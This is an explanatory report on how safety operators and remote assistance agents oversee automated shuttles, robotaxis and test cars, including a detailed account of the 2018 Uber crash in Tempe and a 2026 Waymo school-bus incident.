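Hagenzieker and colleagues blame legislation "rather than technical feasibility" for holding automated buses back, whereas the transport companies in AVENUE described mostly technical limits.

The Delft inventory contains evidence for both sides. It lists legislation, technological challenges and passengers' own wishes as reasons for having stewards. It calls the shuttles "not mature" because they stop whenever any object comes within a certain distance, and it criticises projects for choosing places where the technology can cope over places where people need a bus. A legal obstacle alone would not lead projects to make that choice. The inventory also notes that France, Germany and Norway had run more pilots than the Netherlands, and infers that national legislation need not prevent a nationwide rollout.

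The Minnesota operator considered the vehicle completely safe and the operator's role "nearly obsolete", and thought a shuttle on a closed circuit could run without an operator if state law allowed it. He said mixed traffic still required one because of how other people drove around the shuttle. His confidence deserves some weight because he has more daily experience with these vehicles than most researchers. But he also said the operator may need to step in for construction and parked delivery trucks, and those obstacles would remain even if the law changed and other people drove better.

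Research shuttles are a better test of whether the law is the main obstacle, because their developers can write whatever software they like. If it were, these shuttles should already pass parked vans in ordinary traffic whenever an authority allows it.

WATonoBus steers around obstacles within its own lane. Its planning software treats the road as a strip between the kerb and the centre line, and starts with a path down the middle. When the sensors detect an obstacle inside the strip, the software shifts the path away from it and smooths the result into a curve. Bhatt and colleagues designed the bus for a campus ring road with one lane in its direction, where its target speed is 20 km/h. Apart from bus stops and emergencies, its driving decisions are limited to "go" and "stop". It can pass a box at the roadside or a car that leaves enough of the lane free, but the planner is not built to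 handle a van that fills the lane.

The bus ran on weekdays for almost two years, in weather that had stopped earlier shuttles. Bhatt and colleagues do not report how many times humans intervened or whether an operator rode on board. The service is therefore evidence that steering within a lane was technically possible, but not that the software could do it unsupervised. The design also did not include moving into the oncoming lane, which the passing example requires.

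*Empowering Autonomous Shuttles with Next-Generation Infrastructure* (Ochs, Yazgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a shuttle from the FZI Research Center for Information Technology in Karlsruhe, Germany, that no longer follows a "virtual rail" and can plan its own way around obstacles. Laser scanners at two bus stops sent the shuttle the positions of pedestrians by radio, and a connected crossing transmitted whether the signal was in the shuttle's favour. Such sensors could in principle solve the problem of the van blocking the view, since a scanner farther along the street can detect a car that the minibus cannot.

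The trial did not test that. It took place indoors at a three-day trade fair, where the shuttle made 207 recorded trips between the two stops, about seven and a half hours of driving. There was no oncoming traffic, and the bus-stop scanners reported people, not cars. A safety driver selected each trip, and a control centre monitored the system. Pedestrians crossed against their red light in 65 of 208 crossings, mostly to see what the shuttle would do, and some of the resulting stops lasted more than 40 seconds. Ochs and colleagues conclude that the shuttles still have to work without a safety operator and that the roadside equipment must be able to handle non-automated vehicles.

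FZI's work on real streets is the best evidence for the legal explanation. *One Stack to Rule them All* (2024) reports more than 3,000 km of automated driving, split between a closed campus and a Karlsruhe district with narrow streets, parked vehicles and junctions with poor visibility. The shuttles also carried passengers, with safety drivers from the local transport company who lacked the developers' knowledge of the system. Software that copes with such streets is much more capable than that of a minibus that stops and waits behind every van. But the distance alone does not show how often a safety driver took over, or how many of those kilometres involved crossing into the oncoming lane.

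On this evidence, technological limits were the main reason the commercial minibuses in the European trials did not pass parked vans. Legislation better explains why an operator was on board than what she had to do there. For newer software such as FZI's, the law may be becoming more important relative to technology. Settling this would require a log of interventions from a service permitted to cross the centre line, and neither Hagenzieker and colleagues nor the research teams provide one.

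### What caution costs on the street

Keeping functions off and speeds low is usually safe for people inside the minibus, but the effect on people outside is less certain. Morris and colleagues studied this effect in Rochester, Minnesota, where an EasyMile shuttle called the Med City Mover ran through a busy part of the city centre at no more than about 11 miles per hour. It did not leave its lane to overtake and did not turn right on a red light, which drivers there are often allowed to do. Operators reported that other drivers overtook it aggressively near pedestrians.

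The researchers watched traffic on 27 days at crosswalks without traffic lights. One would step up to the kerb, place a foot in the road and wait for drivers to yield, while a colleague recorded what happened. They were looking in particular for the "multiple threat pass", in which one vehicle stops for a pedestrian and a second overtakes it. The stopped vehicle hides the pedestrian from the second driver, who may reach the crosswalk at full speed just as the pedestrian steps out.

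| At crosswalks without traffic lights, on the shuttle's route | Crossings involving the shuttle | Crossings with ordinary vehicles only |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings observed | 55 | 924 |
| Vehicles that failed to yield, per 100 crossings | 16 | 74 |
| Multiple threat passes | 10 | 5 |
| Multiple threat passes per 100 crossings | 18 | 0.5 |

The shuttle itself yielded to pedestrians 95% of the time at junctions with traffic lights, compared with 84% for ordinary vehicles. But the rate of multiple threat passes was about 36 times higher when the shuttle was involved.

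That ratio rests on only fifteen passes and could easily have come out much lower or higher. Part of it may also arise because the shuttle stops when it should, since a driver can only make this kind of pass after another vehicle has stopped. Even so, the gap is too wide to dismiss, and other observations are consistent with it. Over 191 straight stretches of the route, researchers riding in the shuttle counted 279 vehicles changing lanes from behind it. When they drove their own vehicles along the same streets at normal speed, they counted 9 over 200 stretches. Other drivers also cut in front of the shuttle 182 times, compared with 14 times for the researchers' vehicles. A car that cuts in can trigger an emergency stop, which may throw passengers forward and surprise the driver behind.

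To find out what made drivers overtake, the team showed videos to 85 visitors at the Minnesota State Fair. Each visitor watched four videos in random order, following the shuttle and a white van at 10 and 25 miles per hour. Every video ended with the vehicle stopping at a crosswalk, and the visitor then chose to wait or pass. Visitors passed more often after the slow drives, and the type of vehicle made no clear difference. The slow videos lasted about 90 seconds and the fast ones about 35, so impatience with the longer wait could have contributed as much as the speed.

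Another problem was that the shuttle flashed its hazard lights when it yielded to pedestrians, and many people thought it was loading or unloading passengers. In a driving simulator study with 46 participants, drivers who saw a rear screen with text and a pedestrian symbol were almost twice as likely to stop and wait as those who saw hazard lights, and almost 40% less likely to make a multiple threat pass.

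The Minnesota Department of Transportation, which sponsored the study, published a summary in February 2025, *Safety Considerations Associated with Driverless Shuttles*. It recommends replacing the hazard lights with such a screen and running the shuttles faster. The screen is a fairly simple change, but the sensors' limits make running faster harder. With the same gentle braking as before, a shuttle needs about 10 m to stop from 11 miles per hour and about 52 m from the street's limit of 25. It would need to detect a pedestrian much earlier, and each false alarm would mean braking from a higher speed. Morris and colleagues also recommend keeping slow shuttles out of mixed traffic with many vehicles, large speed differences and frequent roadworks.

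## Giving hard decisions to an operator on board

When a function is missing or switched off, the safety operator does that task instead. An experienced bus driver would find most of this work easy. Judging when to take over from the software, often from an awkward seat, and then handing control back correctly are harder.

### From pressing "go" to re-engaging

*Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* describes the operators' routine on a shuttle that ran between two residential communities and a medical centre early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Four operators staffed the 13-week service, which catered for older and disabled people and carried about 1,500 passengers. The shuttle ran at no more than 18 km/h and only on sunny or cloudy days. The manufacturer refused to release its operating data, so the account is based on what the operators noticed.

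A single trip could involve all of these steps:

1. Leave the stop. The operator starts the shuttle with a button on a screen.
2. Clear the junction. The shuttle stops, and she watches the traffic from the side and presses the button when the way is clear. At some four-way junctions the laser scanners find too few landmarks to fix the shuttle's position, so she drives across by hand.
3. Pass the obstacle. She takes manual control and steers around it with a controller.
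4. Return to the path. She stops within three metres of the recorded path, with the shuttle pointing within 10 degrees of the path's direction.
5. Re-engage. She switches the automation back on, provided the shuttle's positioning is working.

The 3 m limit is much looser than the centimetres that AVENUE's minibuses required, but it leaves the operator with more to check. A shuttle 3 m to one side of the path and pointing 10 degrees towards it must travel about 17 m to reach it in a straight line. Three metres is also roughly the width of a traffic lane, so the shuttle could meet the condition while on the wrong side of the road.

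Re-engaging automated mode could go wrong without warning. The shuttle might brake hard or turn sharply if it had lost its position and the operator had not realised. The navigation software could also plan a wrong route after a manual detour. In one severe case, the shuttle swerved almost 45 degrees and nearly threw the operator off his seat.

A screen showed the satellite connection and the state of the sensors, but it hung above the operator's head, where it was hard to read while watching the road. The seat had no backrest, and the restart button was awkward to reach from it.

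Fox and Martelaro (2025) found much the same problems several years later, when they observed and interviewed attendants on automated shuttles in several US cities for *Real-world observations and human factors evaluation of AV shuttle operations*. The seats gave too little support, and the attendants had to keep twisting to see around the vehicle. They also had to raise their arms to use the display, which made their input less accurate. At one site with complex traffic and frequent manual driving, attendants described the work as mentally and physically tiring. Fox and Martelaro give few figures, so the scale of the problem is unclear. Manufacturers expect to remove the attendants, so they may have little interest in designing a good workplace for them.

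The work can also injure operators. Anund, Ludovic and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons learned from setting up a demonstration site with autonomous shuttle operation*, compared experience from Brussels, Linköping in Sweden and Turin. Hard braking had injured operators at two of their sites. Operators cannot easily hold on to anything else while holding a control unit, so one site fitted an extendable safety arm to steady them. The screens did not show why a shuttle had stopped, which made further hard stops difficult to prevent.

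Operators in the British MultiCAV trial were much happier. For *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024) interviewed six bus drivers who supervised an automated minibus in Oxfordshire in 2023. The minibus first circled a business park near Didcot, then ran a 10 km round trip to the railway station, at up to 40 mph on part of the route. The drivers had between 4 and 16 years' experience and received less than two days of extra training. They were told, "if in doubt, take back control".

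At first the drivers took over often. Three of them reported two to four takeovers on each 12-minute circuit of the business park, not counting the places that always required manual driving. As they learned how the minibus behaved, their reasons for taking over changed. One driver knew that it braked harshly near the entrance to an old power station, so he often took over before it got there. Others drove manually at busy times to avoid holding up traffic.

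In MultiCAV, leaving a function off also made the operator's task harder at times. The driving system had a function for passing stationary vehicles, but the project did not use it. The minibus stopped behind them instead, sometimes so close that the operator needed full steering lock to get around.

### Consent, veto and noticing unprompted

Pressing "go" at a junction and stopping a minibus that has missed a car differ in what happens when the operator does nothing.

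With consent, the vehicle waits until the operator agrees. The restart at the junction works this way, and Anund and colleagues report that some shuttles request permission from an onboard or remote operator before overtaking an obstacle. The software plans the manoeuvre, and the operator judges whether it is safe. If she is distracted, the shuttle waits and the passengers are delayed. A careless approval is still dangerous, though, and an operator who has approved many sensible requests may check the next one less closely.

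With a veto, the vehicle goes ahead unless the operator stops it, but she can anticipate when she will have to decide. The Virginia shuttle gave its operator a veto by slowing automatically before each mid-block crosswalk. A veto is less forgiving than consent because the vehicle goes ahead if she isn't paying attention, but she needs to be fully alert only for a few seconds at known places.

Sometimes the operator gets no signal that a decision is needed. When the minibus in Koppl failed to detect fast cars, the operator had to realise that it was not going to respond and stop it before the car arrived. Noticing a problem without a prompt is the hardest of these tasks because it requires constant attention and the software does not help.

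One operator may do all of this within a few minutes, and a phrase such as "supervised by a trained operator" does not distinguish between these tasks. A city can ask the supplier what the vehicle would do at each difficult place on the route if the operator looked away for ten seconds.

### Why people miss a rare failure

After Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reviewed research on this problem. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. People pay too little attention to a system because it usually works, a lapse researchers call automation complacency. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and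 aviation crashes, and the NTSB found it in the grounding of a passenger ship.

People detect failures less reliably when failures are rare, so better software can make the person supervising it less effective. The operator of a minibus that makes one mistake a month may sit through hundreds of uneventful laps before the next one, without the constant reminders to watch the vehicle that a mistake on every lap would give her.

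Most of the research the NTSB cites on complacency is from other fields, and none of it is later than 2010. The NTSB gives no detection rates from the experiments, so its review is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. However, the pattern also fits two crashes involving Level 2 cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018, in which the NTSB had already identified driver inattention and overreliance on automation.

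In an apparent exception, none of MultiCAV's six drivers said that supervising the minibus was boring or that they had trouble concentrating, and neither service had a safety incident or near miss. But the drivers usually worked in pairs and swapped places every hour or two. On the business park, they also took over two to four times per circuit, or once every three to six minutes, which left little time to become complacent. On the longer route, one driver estimated that one or two takeovers were necessary in a trip of about 40 minutes. As the minibus improved, the conditions that had helped to keep the drivers alert were beginning to disappear.

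Flower and colleagues relied on interviews and did not measure takeover times or eye movements. The drivers were proud of the work and keen to continue, which may have made their answers more positive. Their experience shows that people can supervise a minibus willingly and without incident for several weeks, but it provides little evidence about the same job after two years.

The interviews do suggest how over-trust could develop. One driver watched the minibus go up on the kerb at a roundabout and did not take control immediately, because it usually corrected itself. Another said that if it veered off course, he would wait to take control until it began to cross the white line. Both may have judged the vehicle correctly, but operators learn to wait a little longer each time the vehicle corrects itself, and that delay is dangerous when it does not.

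Even an operator who notices a problem needs time to act. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, Uber's operator took control three seconds after an alert warned her that the system was disengaging. This was a single routine takeover, so she might have been faster in an emergency. In three seconds, a minibus at 18 km/h travels 15 m, while a car at 44 mph travels 59 m. The minibus's low speed gives its operator more room to react than a test driver has on a fast road.

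Tests can make human responses look better than they would be in traffic. Fox and Martelaro watched Canadian bus drivers test a collision warning system at no more than 20 km/h, with one simulated pedestrian at a time. The drivers often missed the visual alerts because of where the panels were, and relied on a sound that came later. Some braked early by instinct, although the test was meant to measure their reaction to the alert. They also knew that a pedestrian was coming, which an operator would not know in traffic after many uneventful laps.

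### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing a modified Volvo XC90 on public roads in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez was the only person on board. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when Elaine Herzberg began to push her bicycle across a wide road, outside a crosswalk. The car hit and killed her.

The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera facing the operator.

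| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it predicted she would go | What the car and the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | – | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; outside the car's path | Radar detected her; the car was travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | The car kept its speed |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | The car kept its speed |
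| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | The car was 74 m away, leaving a bend |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane | The car kept its speed |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | The car kept its speed |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | The car kept its speed |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around her |
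| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Steering around her was no longer possible; a one-second delay in braking began |
| About 1 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the system planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Vasquez turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

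The sensors tracked Herzberg throughout, but the software failed to predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and could no longer detect that she was moving sideways. It treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's human operators, by contrast, practised for such crossings with motorised dummies on a closed course.

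The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called "action suppression", during which the system held back hard braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The company added the pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. But the system did not alert the operator when the pause began, so she had to notice the emergency herself.

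After the pause, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision without decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing its deceleration by more than 5 m/s² each second. If it could not avoid the collision within those limits, it would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

The car was about 22 m from Herzberg when the pause began. A rough calculation suggests that braking immediately within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, because the braking would have taken over a second to reach full strength. After the crash, Uber allowed braking to build up four times as fast. With that change and no pause, the same calculation gives an impact speed of a little over 20 mph.

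The system had lost more time earlier, taking more than four seconds after it first detected Herzberg to recognize an emergency. Uber later simulated the scenario with a September 2018 version of its software, which identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her.

### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking system, separate from Uber's software, that could warn the driver about a pedestrian and brake by itself. Uber's modification switched this system off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands.

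Volvo simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and stood to benefit from a good result. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy and a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

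By December 2018, Uber had changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the two braking systems so that both could run at once. These changes resolved a real technical conflict within nine months. Until then, Uber kept a function switched off that already worked in ordinary cars, and relied on the operator to do the same job without an alert.

Uber had clearly instructed its operators to watch the road, with their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training, had driven this route 73 times in automated mode and had received a performance award. But while the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. On the previous lap, she had looked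 down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, without incident.

Vasquez told investigators that she had been monitoring the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her record unusual events, but the tablet's log showed no interaction at that time. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

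Uber could have detected the phone use because a camera faced the operator on every trip, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their few reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. It kept no record of how many reviews found nothing, so we can't calculate how often reviews found a violation. Even so, Uber should have realized from these 18 cases that its rule was not enough.

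In autumn 2017, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in the passenger seat to record unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet let the operator in the driver's seat make the notes herself, which freed staff to run more test cars. Uber treated removing the second person as an operational decision. The NTSB pointed out that a colleague can also spot a hazard and remind the operator of her responsibilities, and that the remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. According to Fortune (2019), Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, used two people in its test cars.

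The NTSB described the system as intended for Level 4, while Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* calls the car Level 3. Under either classification, Vasquez was doing the job of a Level 2 driver.

### Who was punished

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family and withdrew more than ninety test vehicles from Arizona's roads. In March 2019, a county prosecutor concluded there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable.

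The case against the operator, Vasquez, lasted much longer. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, as reported in NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her offence was an undesignated felony, which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

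The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to people in Vasquez's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, even if the operator had little control over it, and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

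The Tempe crash fits part of this description. Uber chose the braking rules, switched off Volvo's system, removed the second person from the car and neglected the camera footage, but only the operator was convicted of a crime. The *Arizona State Law Journal* article asks whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly in such a situation.

That question is fairer to ask about operators in general than about this crash. Vasquez had some control, since she could have watched the road and would probably have had enough time to react. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to address operators' complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department. An operator who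 was watching the road but could see the hazard only a second before impact would be a much clearer example of a moral crumple zone.

The MultiCAV interviews suggest that operators may accept this blame in advance. One driver laughed as he said the machine had no responsibility at all, and the drivers' trainer was clear that they were legally responsible. A driver can therefore bear full responsibility even when the system does most of the driving. Another driver put his own contribution to the driving at two out of ten and the system's at eight.

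### Can trained, monitored operators prevent such crashes?

A developer might reply that Tempe was an exception and that trained, monitored operators have supervised a great deal of testing without killing anyone. Uber's earlier record gives this some support. By March 2018, its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. From September 2016 until the fatal crash, the company recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, and in two more, pedestrians vandalised a stationary test car.

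In the remaining two cases, the test car hit something. In one, it struck a bent post that stuck out into its lane. In the other, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. She may well have prevented a worse crash, but the case shows that intervening also has risks.

Uber's clean record on the route is weak evidence of safety. By a standard statistical rule, an event that has not happened in 50,000 independent trips has a true rate of at most about three in 50,000, or one in 17,000, with 95% confidence. The risk of a fatal crash could therefore still have been fairly high. The minibus trials offer even weaker evidence. MultiCAV ran for twelve weeks without an incident, and the EZ10 in Virginia had no crash among its 41 safety-critical events, but both made far fewer trips, and the EZ10 ran much more slowly.

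Crash counts are also a poor measure of how well operators supervise. On the lap before she hit Herzberg, Vasquez looked away for 26.5 seconds on the same road, and without the later crash the trip would have been recorded as safe. A better test would measure how often and for how long operators look away, and how often they have to correct the vehicle. Uber had cameras that could have provided the figures on looking away.

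The reply also combines training with monitoring, but the Tempe case shows that an operator can be trained without being monitored. Vasquez's training included pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, but Uber lacked monitoring in practice.

Uber made large changes before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. Two people rode in each car, and one of them only watched the road and stood ready to take over. If the operator looked away for several seconds, a new camera system alerted her and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. The NTSB said these measures began to address the failures of oversight, but it published no figures on how many lapses the cameras caught or how many remained.

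Uber also reduced its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph and restricted testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. These changes make it hard to credit the cameras alone with any later improvement. At 25 mph, a car covers about 34 m during three seconds of inattention, compared with 59 m at the Tempe car's speed.

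## Handing decisions to people in a control room

Uber's operator in Tempe sat behind the wheel and had to notice for herself that the software had missed a danger. Waymo's remote agents answer questions sent by one car after another, and they do not watch a moving car in case it makes a mistake.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provides more than 400,000 rides a week. Roughly half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A team of senior agents, all in the United States, responds to collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

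Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven developers how their remote staff work. Waymo and Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, both replied on 17 February 2026, and Waymo published its account the same day. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that Aurora's staff can only inform or advise a lorry, which should stay safe even if nobody answers its request for help. Waymo's letter describes the procedure in more detail.

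### From the car's question to the agent's answer

A request at Waymo passes through these steps:

1. The automated driving system finds a situation ambiguous and sends a request. It may do so even when it could confidently proceed, because Waymo treats the second opinion as an extra safeguard.
2. Waymo's software assigns the request to a free agent who is certified for that type of question.
3. The agent looks at the car's camera images and sensor data, according to Changing Lanes, a newsletter that summarises an explainer Waymo published in 2024.
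4. Meanwhile, the system stays in control and continues to work on the problem. It resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers.
5. If the question is still open, the agent supplies a fact or suggests a path.
6. The system checks the suggestion against current conditions, then follows, delays or rejects it.
7. The agent returns to a common pool and waits for the next request, which may come from any car.

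Waymo says requests take "a matter of seconds" to answer on average, but doesn't give a number. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as those to check whether anyone is still in the car or whether the last passenger left a mess.

This resembles the consent an onboard operator gives by pressing "go" at a junction, except that the car does not always wait for it. If the view clears while the agent is still looking, the car may drive on. The agent also does not have to watch through long, uneventful periods, which people do badly.

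A Waymo video illustrates the car's power to reject advice. An agent suggests a path, but the car delays because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make space, the agent proposes rejoining the road, and the car does so. Waymo chose the example, but it shows the kind of error this check can catch. The car's sensors detect the cyclist, so the system can compare the suggested path with what it has measured.

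Facts supplied by a remote operator are harder for the system to check. If it requests help identifying an object because its own classification is uncertain, it has little evidence for detecting a wrong answer.

A remote operator can also help by changing one of the vehicle's limits. Suppose an automated delivery vehicle is 1.8 m wide and keeps a safety zone of 1 m on each side, so it needs a gap of 3.8 m. A parked van leaves only 3.2 m, so the vehicle stops. The operator looks at the video, judges that nobody is about to open the van's door, and reduces the safety zone to 0.6 m on each side. The vehicle now needs only 3 m and steers itself through.

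The operator in this example makes the hard decision without touching the steering. The software already had the width of the gap, but it needed a person to accept the extra risk. Its ability to reject bad advice offers less protection here because she has changed the standard it uses to check the path.

In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme, spending several days at one of its sites. According to Waymo, the audit confirmed that the programme follows industry guidance on remote assistance, including the distinction between remote assistance and remote driving. This is useful evidence about the agents' role, but it doesn't show how often their answers are right.

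### Tesla's remote driving and the other companies' limits

Six of the seven companies told Markey that their remote staff cannot drive a vehicle. Tesla's letter describes a wider set of powers.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Remote driving? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice, for instance about an unusual road closure | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | No |
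| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row | No |
| Nuro | Give limited input in unusual or ambiguous situations | No |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths and, in rare cases, prompt a stopped car to creep forward | No, by Waymo's account |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, move the car a short distance, or take direct control | Yes, at up to 10 mph |

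Tesla calls direct control a last resort. A remote operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits the speed to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says direct control must begin from a standstill. Before accepting commands, the car also checks the quality of the connection and the condition of its own systems.

There is a reasonable practical argument for letting a remote operator drive a Tesla that is stuck in a bad position, since the car would otherwise have to wait for someone to come and move it. But an operator who does this is a remote driver, even though Tesla's letter calls her a remote assistance operator. Tesla did not tell the senator how often operators drive the cars, or whether a car would still brake by itself for a pedestrian while an operator was driving. Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese companies Baidu Apollo Go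 and WeRide also use remote operators who can drive.

Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman argues that a person can be a driver without having an accelerator pedal, and that a Waymo car arguably drops to Level 2 for tens of seconds while it asks for help. SAE International's standard allows a vehicle to change level during a trip, but Waymo's agents don't watch for hazards throughout, as a Level 2 driver does. The standard also treats telling a vehicle that an object is an empty bag as assistance. Koopman's argument is strongest when the agent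 identifies an object for the car, because recognising objects is part of the driving task.

### How often people help

None of the seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey how often its staff intervene. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), his office's analysis of their replies, argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy.

Waymo reasonably objects that a raw count of requests reveals little about its system, since most requests need no answer. But the senator also asked what proportion of sessions change the vehicle's driving plan, which would exclude requests the car resolved itself and checks for a dirty seat. Waymo withheld that figure as a trade secret. It said that requests per mile have fallen materially, but gave neither the old rate nor the new one.

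Motional came closest to an informative answer, with figures directly about the parked-van problem. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. Motional attributes the drop to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance.

These figures are shares of all requests, so the size of the improvement depends on how the number of other requests changed. Suppose Motional's vehicles made 100 requests over some distance in 2022, 90 of them for static obstacles. If the other ten stayed the same, a 6% share today means fewer than one request for static obstacles over that distance, a drop of about 99%. If the other requests grew from 10 to 100, a 6% share means about six for static obstacles, and people help slightly more often overall. Either way, the software has taken over much of a task that onboard operators of the European minibuses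 did by hand, but it is unclear how much remote work is left.

### How far a car travels during the delay

Video takes time to reach the control room, and an answer takes time to come back. During that delay, the car travels a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the delay. The companies gave Markey's office these one-way delays in milliseconds (ms).

| Connection | One-way delay | Distance at 10 mph | Distance at 35 mph |
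|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, low end of usual range | 100 ms | 0.4 m | 1.6 m |
| Waymo, US centres (median) | 150 ms | 0.7 m | 2.3 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 0.9 m | 3.1 m |
| Waymo, centres abroad (median) | 250 ms | 1.1 m | 3.9 m |
| Motional, vehicle to agent | 300 ms | 1.3 m | 4.7 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 1.5 m | 5.2 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 2.2 m | 7.8 m |

Markey's office criticises Waymo because its connection to the Philippines is two-thirds slower than its connection within the United States. The difference is 100 ms, in which a car at 35 mph travels 1.6 m. If an agent needs three seconds to look and answer, the car travels another 47 m, so her response time matters far more than her location.

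Even when the car is stopped, the scene can change before the answer arrives. A cyclist riding at 5 m per second travels 15 m during the three-second wait. The system therefore has to recheck a suggested path when the car starts to move, however good the connection is.

Remote driving is much more sensitive to delay. Suppose sending the images and commands takes half a second in total, and the remote driver needs one second to react to a pedestrian. At 10 mph, the car travels 6.7 m before it begins to brake. At 35 mph, it would travel 23 m, which helps explain Tesla's low speed limit. Markey's office cites research suggesting that even a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no study or federal standard sets a comparable limit for remote assistance. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that allows its remote staff to drive, gave no delay figures.

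A lost connection is a different problem from a slow one. Waymo, Motional, Nuro and Zoox all told Senator Markey that their vehicles can reach a safe state without a connection. Markey's office concludes from this that the vehicles rely on timely human help. The design does imply that they need a connection to keep offering a service, but not that they need one to avoid a crash. Level 4 requires a fallback that works without a person.

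### A school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a human agent gave a Waymo car a wrong answer, which led it to pass a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video from the bus's cameras.

East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, has two through-lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central divider. At about 7:55, in daylight and clear weather, a westbound bus stopped in the right lane with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop and wait when a bus displays these signals.

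The Waymo car, an empty Jaguar, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then drove past the bus in the other westbound lane. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus in the adjacent eastbound lane.

An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove on past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

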